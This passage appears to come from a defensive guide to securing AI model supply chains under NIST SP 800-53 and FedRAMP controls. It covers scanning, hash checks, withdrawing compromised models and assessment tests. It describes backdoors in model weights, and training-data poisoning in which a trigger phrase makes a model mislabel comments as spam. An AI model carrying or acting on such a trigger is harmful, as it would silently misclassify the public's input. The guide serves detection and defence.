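These figures show how widely people reuse models despite public warnings, but they don't show how many systems an attacker could harm. A scanner flagged the models, and scanners produce many false alarms. The most referenced model was a small one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

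Few of the flagged models had descendants, but four of them accounted for 206 of the 419 derived models, or about half. Ultralytics' YOLO11 had 100 descendants, and the other three had 50, 32 and 24. An organization could therefore check the parents of its models first, since one bad parent may affect several of them.

The database had flagged 43 of the derived models (about 10%), but the other 376 were not necessarily safe. Nguyen and colleagues examined a sentiment classifier they call `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, which the database had flagged for code in its pickle file. Of its 24 derived models, most had no scan result and only four had moved to safetensors.

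A derived model may not contain the harmful code, even if it is also a pickle file, because fine-tuning normally loads the weights and saves them to a new file without the old file's code. However, the machine that did the fine-tuning may already have run that code.

The count of 419 is probably too low. The team relied on the `base_model` tag, which names a model's parent, but uploaders can leave it out. A GitHub search can also miss references in configuration files and private code.

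The team then analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. It found no check of a model's hash or origin among the common patterns in this code. The method looked for structures that recur across many projects, so it could have missed rare checks. An organization may also verify a model before the code runs.

It also counted 533 places where the code loaded a model flagged for unsafe deserialization without an explicit safeguard. Some of these are probably safe, because the count includes calls to PyTorch's loader that don't set the weights-only option, which is now on by default.

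Programs often put a model's name in a variable or pass it through a helper function before loading the model. Searching only loading commands for the name would miss these programs, so it's better to search all code and configuration files.

### Withdrawing a model and everything made from it

The type of problem determines which derived models are affected:

| Problem in the original | Derived models | What else to check |
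|---|---|---|
| Harmful code in a pickle file | The code usually doesn't carry over, but it could have altered the weights while it ran | Every machine that loaded the original |
| A harmful chat template | Affected if they kept the template | Actions taken by agents that used it |
| A backdoor in the weights | Presumed affected, because fine-tuning and compression may not remove it | Past answers |

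Suppose an agency uses a model to sort public comments by subject. On 5 October the developer announces that somebody poisoned the training data, and that a certain phrase makes the model label a comment as spam. The agency approved the model on 2 March, and has since compressed it for use on laptops and fine-tuned it to sort complaints. It finds 14 copies:

| Search | What it finds | Copies |
|---|---|---|
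| Hash of the original weights | One copy in the registry, four on servers and one in a backup | 6 |
| Registry link to the compressed model, then that model's hash | One copy in the registry and three on laptops | 4 |
| Registry link to the fine-tuned model, then that model's hash | One copy in the registry and two on servers | 3 |
| The model's name in code and container images | One copy inside a contractor's tool | 1 |

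A search for the original hash alone would have missed eight of the 14. The agency could handle the withdrawal as follows:

1. Mark the original as withdrawn, and put its hash on a list of forbidden models that every server checks at load. Deleting it from the registry wouldn't stop a server from loading a local copy.
2. Run the searches in the table, and follow the links from each derived model to any models made from it. Put every result on the forbidden list too.
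3. Stop the programs that are running these models, because the list doesn't affect a copy already in memory.
4. Switch to a reserve model, or have staff sort the comments by hand. The previous revision is a poor reserve unless the developer can show that its training data was clean. A model from a different publisher is safer, and SR-3(1), on having diverse sources, would support keeping one ready.
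5. Keep one isolated copy as evidence and delete the others under SR-12, which covers the disposal of components. Label the backup so that nobody restores the model from it.
6. Ask the contractor to replace its tool, and warn anybody who received the fine-tuned model from the agency.
7. Review past work. If the agency sorted 180,000 comments between March and October and 36 contain the trigger phrase, staff can read those 36. If the developer hadn't identified the phrase, they would have to check a sample of the comments labelled as spam and might miss some.
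8. Approve a replacement, then repeat the fine-tuning and compression from it. The agency can reuse its own training data, but it has to test each result as a new model.
9. Repeat the searches, and try to load each withdrawn model on a test server. The agency can close the incident when the only copies left are the evidence and the labelled backup, and the server refuses every withdrawn model.

The agency may want to delay step 8 if no good replacement exists, but steps 1 to 3 shouldn't wait for one. If the registry has accurate links, the agency could finish those first steps within hours. Without the links, it would have to ask each team what it had built from the model, and could easily miss the three laptops.

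## Writing the control statements and assessing them

An assessor needs a written statement of how the system meets each control, and evidence that the statement is true. The example here is an agency's own moderate-impact system, which summarizes building inspection reports. It has four servers and runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) from a model hub. A separate intake machine downloads and scans models, and an internal registry stores approved copies. The system loads 11 of the files in the model's repository, and four of those 11 hold weights in safetensors format.

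### The completed statements

The table fills in the blanks for SI-3 and SI-7 with the wording in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*. SI-7(6) has no blank, but the agency still has to describe how it meets that control.

| Control | The agency's statement |
|---|---|
| SI-3(a) | The intake machine runs signature-based antivirus software and two non-signature-based model scanners. One scanner reads the files. The other loads the model on an isolated machine and makes a test prediction. The same tools scan any model that leaves the registry for another system. |
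| SI-3(b) | The tools fetch updates every night and install them automatically once they pass a test with a harmless file. |
| SI-3(c)(1) | The tools scan the registry and all four servers every Sunday. They scan outside files in real time at the endpoint, as the intake machine downloads them and before any program opens them. |
| SI-3(c)(2) | The tools quarantine the file and alert the security desk and the model approver. |
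| SI-3(d) | The model approver reviews each quarantined file within two working days and releases harmless ones by hash. Until then, the system keeps running the approved revision. |
| SI-7(a) | Each server compares the SHA-256 hashes of the 11 model files with manifest M-014. Missing and extra files count as changes. |
| SI-7(b) | The server refuses to load the model, keeps the altered file, stops taking requests and alerts the incident response team. |
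| SI-7(1) | The check covers the 11 files and the manifest. It runs at server startup, when a model enters the registry, before every load, and monthly on stored copies. |
| SI-7(6) | The check uses SHA-256 hashes and the agency's signature on the manifest. |
| SI-7(7) | Incident response covers any changed, missing or extra file in the model folder, and any change to the manifest. |

SI-3(c)(1) lets an organization select "endpoint", "network entry and exit points", or both. The agency selected only the endpoint because its network scanner can't read encrypted downloads. If it had selected both, an assessor could fail it over a network scan it didn't need.

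Quarantine isn't always the right response. For systems that control physical equipment, CSF Tools' *SI-3* gives the example of sending a notification instead, to limit disruption.

The supply chain statements depend more on people:

| Control | The agency's statement |
|---|---|
| SR-3 | The supply chain lead and the model approver review weaknesses in the model's supply chain every quarter, and assign each one to a person. The chosen controls are a list of approved publishers, the intake machine, pinned revisions and a reserve model. The supply chain risk management plan documents them. |
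| SR-4 | The agency documents, monitors and maintains the provenance of the 11 files, the parent model and any converted copy. Each entry gives its source and whether anybody confirmed it. |
| SR-4(3) | Staff verify the developer's signature on arrival, using the signer named on the developer's website. |
| SR-5 | Staff obtain models only through the intake machine, and only from accounts on the approved list. |
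| SR-5(2) | The agency scans and tests the model before selecting or accepting it, and before any modification or update. |
| SR-6 | The agency reviews the publisher and the hub before each new revision and every six months. |
| SR-8 | The contractor that maintains the servers has agreed to report compromises. The model's publisher has no such agreement, so a script checks its repository daily. The agency tracks the missing agreement as a weakness. |
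| SR-10 | Staff inspect the model files on one randomly chosen server each month, and on all four after news of a compromise at the hub or publisher. |
| SR-11 | Staff confirm that the developer's website links to the hub account before downloading. They report counterfeits to the hub and to the real developer. |

In the SR-8 entry, the agency admits a gap. If it claimed to have "appropriate agreements with all suppliers", the assessor could ask for the publisher's agreement and, finding none, would have reason to doubt the other statements.

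The US cybersecurity agency CISA has an overlay for high value assets, which are systems especially important to the government. As reproduced by Kressel and colleagues, the overlay includes SR-4(3) and SR-5(2), which the ordinary baselines leave out. An agency that already follows it may therefore have control statements for both that it can extend to models.

### A weak statement and a testable one

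A weak statement for SI-7 could read:

> The agency uses industry-standard tools to protect the integrity of its AI models.

This statement would be true if somebody had compared one weights file with its hash a year ago. It doesn't specify which files to check, when to check them or what to do if a check fails, so no observation could contradict it.

An assessor could show that the agency's own statement is false by finding a twelfth file that the system loads, a server that loads the model without checking it, or an altered file that loads anyway. The statement takes more work to maintain, because each new revision will need a new manifest and may have a different number of files. The agency should update the statement as part of approving each revision.

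A specific control statement can also promise more than the system does. "The system continuously monitors all model files" sounds stronger than a promise to check files before each load, but a server that checks them only then would not meet it.

### Examine, interview and test

SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide to assessing the controls, reached its fifth revision in January 2022 and describes three methods (NIST, 2022). Examining means reviewing or observing things such as documents, settings and staff activities. Interviewing means asking people how something works or whether it happens. Testing means operating part of the system under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. The assessor should choose the method that suits the question, not the most convenient one (The Art of Service, *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*).

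| Method | SI-3 | SI-7 | SR controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Scanner settings, update history and quarantine records | The manifest, its access permissions and the log of model loads | The approval record, publisher review and provenance record |
| Interview | Ask the model approver about the last false alarm | Ask an operator what happened after the last mismatch | Ask an engineer how to get a model that isn't in the registry |
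| Test | Download a harmless test file | Change one byte in a copy of the model | Attempt a download from an unapproved source |

Each method can miss a problem that another would find. A written procedure may describe a check that somebody has since switched off. An engineer may believe that the check runs on all four servers when it runs on only three. A successful test shows only that the check worked on one server on the day of the test.

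Logs help cover the rest of the year. If four servers each restart once a week, there should be 4 × 13 = 52 starts in a 13-week quarter. Suppose the server platform recorded 52 starts, but the integrity log contains only 49 checks. Either the model loaded three times without a check or the log is incomplete, and the assessor should find out which.

For the supply chain controls, the assessor should start with the running model. The assessor can hash the files on a server, find the matching manifest, and follow it back to the approval and the publisher review. Starting with the approval folder would reveal incomplete paperwork but miss any model deployed without paperwork.

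### Three tests, and the records to keep

| Test | Result that passes | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Download a pickle file that would print a harmless message if loaded | The scanner quarantines the file, both named recipients get an alert, and an incident record opens | The file's hash, scanner version, times of the download and alert, and incident number |
| Change one byte of the chat template on a test server, then start the server | The server refuses to load the model, keeps the altered file and sends an alert | The expected and actual hashes, the server's settings and its log |
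| Request a small public model from a serving server, then request one from an unlisted account on the intake machine | Both requests fail, and each leaves a log entry | The commands, the account and model names, and the firewall and intake logs |

The first test can pass for the wrong reason. This system accepts only safetensors weights, so the intake software may reject a pickle file before it reaches the scanner. That would show that the format rule worked but give no evidence about SI-3. The tester should therefore also submit the file directly to the scanning stage. SI-3(6) requires this kind of test.

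For the second test, the tester should replace a byte instead of adding one, so that the file's size stays the same and a size check can't catch the change. It's also worth restoring the original byte and starting the server again. If the model still doesn't load, the first refusal may have had nothing to do with the hash.

The third test has a similar problem. The tester should first turn off the offline setting in Hugging Face's library so that the request reaches the firewall. Repeating the test with another hub would show whether the firewall blocks only Hugging Face.

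Ideally, one manager knows about the tests in advance but the incident response team doesn't. If the whole team expects an alert, the test reveals little about whether anyone would normally notice one.

### Using SAFE-AI's questions

For each control in its set, SAFE-AI suggests interview questions with sample answers, grouped by environment, AI platform, models and data. Kressel and colleagues intend assessors to add these questions to their usual assessment plans. Some of the questions work well for model files. Under SR-2, for example, the assessor asks how the organization makes sure that changes to an externally maintained model don't harm the system. The agency could answer by describing how it approved the model's last revision.

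Many of the sample answers are too easy to complete, however. The one for SR-4 reads roughly "the provenance of AI models is assured by [methods]", and a team could fill in "documented procedures" without providing any evidence. The questions on SI-3, SI-7 and the SR family need more detail for model files:

| Control | What SAFE-AI asks about models | What to ask as well |
|---|---|---|
| SI-3 | How do the tools scan the "entire model", and how often do they receive updates? | Which formats can the scanner read? What happens to a file that it can't read? |
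| SI-7 | Which tools verify the model's integrity, and what happens after an unauthorized change? | Which files does the check cover? Where did the reference hashes come from? |
| SR-1 and SR-4 | How does the organization assure the model's provenance? | Which entries has somebody confirmed, and which are the publisher's claims? |
| SR-3 | How does the organization track the chain of custody? | Who converted or compressed the files after the developer released them? |
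| SR-5 | No question for models | Can a server download a model without going through the approval process? |
| SR-6 | How does the organization review the model's suppliers? | Does the developer's website link to this account? When did somebody last check? |
| SR-8 | Which agreements cover notification of a compromise? | What does the organization do when the publisher has signed nothing? |
| SR-10 | No question | When did somebody last inspect the running copy? |
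| SR-11 | No question for models | How would staff recognise an altered copy under a similar name? |

The second question for SI-7 is about adversarial training, which trains a model to resist deliberately misleading inputs. This training may make the model more robust, but even a good answer would not show that anybody checks the model's files for changes. The sample answer for SI-3 lets the team state that its scanner detects steganography (hidden code). The assessor should ask for a demonstration, since scanners missed the program hidden in the `Mir2k` files.

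SAFE-AI also includes a question under SI-3 about how the organization monitors for backdoors introduced when someone trains an existing model further. The question is useful whether or not SI-3 covers trained behaviour, as long as the team doesn't answer it with a malware scan.

### The Defense Department's assessment of a model

Under the Defense Department's guide, a model doesn't need its own authorization to operate, but the infrastructure that runs it does. The model goes through a process called Assess and Incorporate, part of the department's "Assess Only" route for technology below the level of a whole system. As DoD describes it, the work runs roughly as follows:

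1. The team identifies the model's security requirements and tailors the controls.
2. It assesses the model and scans the infrastructure and any application around it. If administrators have to fix a serious flaw, the team tests the model again in case the fix affected it.
3. It collects the evidence, including where the model came from, its training background, scan and test results, change records and a software bill of materials.
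4. It adds this evidence to the authorization package of the system that will run the model. A security control assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official makes the decision.

Adding a model to an already authorized system typically doesn't require a new authorization. The authorizing official still makes the final decision, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new authorization.

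Assessing the model separately makes the work easier to reuse. Suppose a second office wants the inspection model for a system that can also send email. If the file hashes match, the scan results and signature check still apply, and so does the publisher review if it is recent. The second office must repeat the one-byte test because its system has its own loading software. The behavioural tests apply only in part because the second system gives the model a new tool. DoD likewise expects officials to review existing evidence against the new use before accepting it.

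According to the guide, there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough. This lets officials ask for more evidence where a failure would be worse, but two officials could reach different decisions on the same evidence. For a free model, the package should label the "training background" as the publisher's claim.

### When a cloud provider hosts the model

A customer that uses a hosted model can't scan or hash the weights, so it has to rely on the provider for those checks. Kressel and colleagues note that the controls for an AI service are typically "hybrid", meaning that the provider does part of the work and the customer does the rest. The customer's security plan should identify each part:

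| Control | What the customer can inherit | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SI-3 | Scanning of the model files | Scan the documents and any adapters that it uploads |
| SI-7 | Hash checks on the hosted copy | Check its own prompts, settings and application code, and specify the model version |
| SR-4 | The record of the model's source, revision and conversions | Keep a copy, and record which version it used on which dates |
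| SR-5(2) | Possibly some test results | Test the model in its own system, before first use and after each version change |
| SR-6 | The provider's review of the model's publisher | Review the provider, and decide whether the model's developer is acceptable |

The customer also remains responsible for limiting what the model can do through its tools. It can inherit a control only if the provider actually performs it for the model. A class B provider doesn't have to implement SI-7 at all, and a class C provider may have left model files off its SI-7 list. The customer should therefore ask for:

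- the provider's completed SI-3 and SI-7 statements, including the list of files that SI-7 covers
- the model's source repository, exact revision and manifest hash, and whether the provider compressed or fine-tuned it
- the date and result of the last test in which an altered model file failed to load
- notice before a version change, with time to test the new version
- notice of any failed integrity check on a model that served the customer

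The last item probably needs its own contract term. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that, under the 2026 rules, providers no longer have to report incidents that involve only a potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A provider that found an altered model and blocked it before use might not have to report the incident, but the customer would still want to know how somebody had altered the model.

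Two FedRAMP documents, the provider's Security Decision Record (described below) and its documentation of third-party resources, may answer some of these questions. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to explain how and why it uses each relevant third-party resource, and how it limits the effect on federal customers' data. An open-weight model from a hub would seem to belong in that documentation, and its absence is a good reason to ask how the provider classifies its models.

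The customer can also look for unannounced changes by sending the same 100 prompts every week and comparing the answers. If the model is open-weight, the customer can also compare them with answers from its own copy of the stated revision. Differences in hardware or settings can change the answers slightly, so a mismatch is a reason to question the provider but doesn't prove tampering. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the model hasn't been tampered with, since a backdoor could remain inactive on all 100 prompts.

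If the provider won't supply evidence for a control, the customer shouldn't mark that control as inherited. The customer can record the gap for the authorizing official, choose another provider or host the model itself.

### What FedRAMP's 2026 rules change

The 2026 rules apply to cloud providers. The agency in the example still writes a security plan for its own system, but the documents it receives from providers will look different. FedRAMP has replaced the provider's system security plan with a package overview and a Security Decision Record. For each rule, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires three things:

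- an explanation of how the provider follows the rule, or why it doesn't and what risk this creates for customers
- verification that the approach is appropriate, or that a senior official accepts the reason for not following the rule
- validation that the measure is in place and working

For SI-7, a good record would contain the statement, the reason for choosing those files and times, and a result such as the one-byte test. FedRAMP's guidance on assessments also requires assessors to summarize what they examined, what evidence they found and where a measure failed. A customer can use that summary to check whether the assessor looked at a model file or only at ordinary software.

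FedRAMP requires annual assessment of SI-3 and, in classes C and D, of SI-7 and SI-7(1). It does not require this for any SR control, so a customer should ask when those controls were last assessed.

The changes take effect in stages. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* gives the first of these deadlines:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Providers must have adopted the new vulnerability rules |
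| 1 January 2027 | The 2026 rules become mandatory, with some grace periods |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new certifications under the current path, called Rev5 |
| 1 August 2027 | Class C providers with a Rev5 certification must have a Security Decision Record, with a grace period until their next assessment |
| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least this date |

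The path that will replace Rev5 is called 20x, and it opened to class B and C providers on 31 August 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Its providers report against short security goals called Key Security Indicators, each linked to related SP 800-53 controls. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes three kinds that matter here:

- **Integrity.** One indicator requires cryptographic methods to validate the integrity of "machine-based information resources". Since October 2026 its related controls have included SI-7(15), CM-14 and SR-11, as well as SI-7. Model files probably count as such resources, but the provider should confirm that it treats them that way.
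- **Supply chain monitoring.** The provider must monitor third-party software automatically, using methods that may include contractual notification or active monitoring. A daily check of a publisher's repository could suit this better than it suits SR-8, which requires agreements.
- **Malicious code.** Three indicators list SI-3 as a related control, but they concern redeploying systems, defining their functions and limiting access. None describes scanning files, so a customer of a 20x provider should ask about model scanning directly.

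FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator in class C, and four in class D. For model integrity, a class C provider could check the model file's hash at every load and verify the developer's signature on the stored copy every week. Two hash checks against the same manifest would be a poor choice, because an error in the manifest would affect both checks.

### Common deficiencies and their repair

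Nobody seems to have published a count of assessment findings about model files. These deficiencies are likely to be common, judging from how people use models and where the tools fail. The deadlines are suggestions for a moderate-impact system:

| Deficiency | How the assessor finds it | Repair and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Servers can download from a hub directly | The test download succeeds | Block the hubs at the firewall within two days |
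| The scanner can't read a model format, or the system treats a failed scan as a pass | The harmless file reaches the registry | Stop new downloads at once, and fix the scanner within two weeks |
| Alerts go to somebody who has left | Nobody responds to a test | Correct the recipients the same day |
| A running model has no approval | Its hash matches no manifest | Isolate it at once, then review or replace it within two weeks |
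| The integrity check covers only the weights | An altered chat template loads | Make the folder read-only at once, and extend the check within 30 days |
| The security plan describes an old revision | The plan and the registry disagree | Update the plan within two weeks |
| The publisher has no notification agreement | No signed agreement exists | Monitor the repository, and review the accepted risk every year |

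Agencies record such weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists each one with its repair dates. An entry for the incomplete integrity check could read:

> On 2 November 2026 a test server loaded a chat template with one altered byte. All four production servers use the same check, which covers only the four weights files. An attacker with write access could change the model's instructions without triggering an alert. The platform team made the model folders read-only on 3 November. It will add the other seven files to the manifest by 13 November and update the servers by 27 November. The platform manager is responsible. The assessor will repeat the test on all four servers by 2 December and attach the results before closing this entry.

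Without the temporary measure, the weakness would remain open for almost a month. The final test matters because the team could update the manifest and still leave one server running the old check.

A Defense Department official who receives a model with unresolved high or critical findings can either refuse to authorize the system or authorize it and justify that decision in the POA&M. The department requires systems without adequate evidence to operate under a limited authorization with conditions. For the inspection system, one condition could be that the agency approves no new models until the scanner passes its test.

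FedRAMP has replaced cloud providers' POA&Ms with a list of accepted weaknesses, because providers mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods. An agency's own POA&M can also become a list of accepted weaknesses if somebody keeps postponing the dates. For a weakness that the agency doesn't expect to repair, such as the missing agreement with the publisher, it's better for the authorizing official to accept the risk explicitly and set a date to review it.
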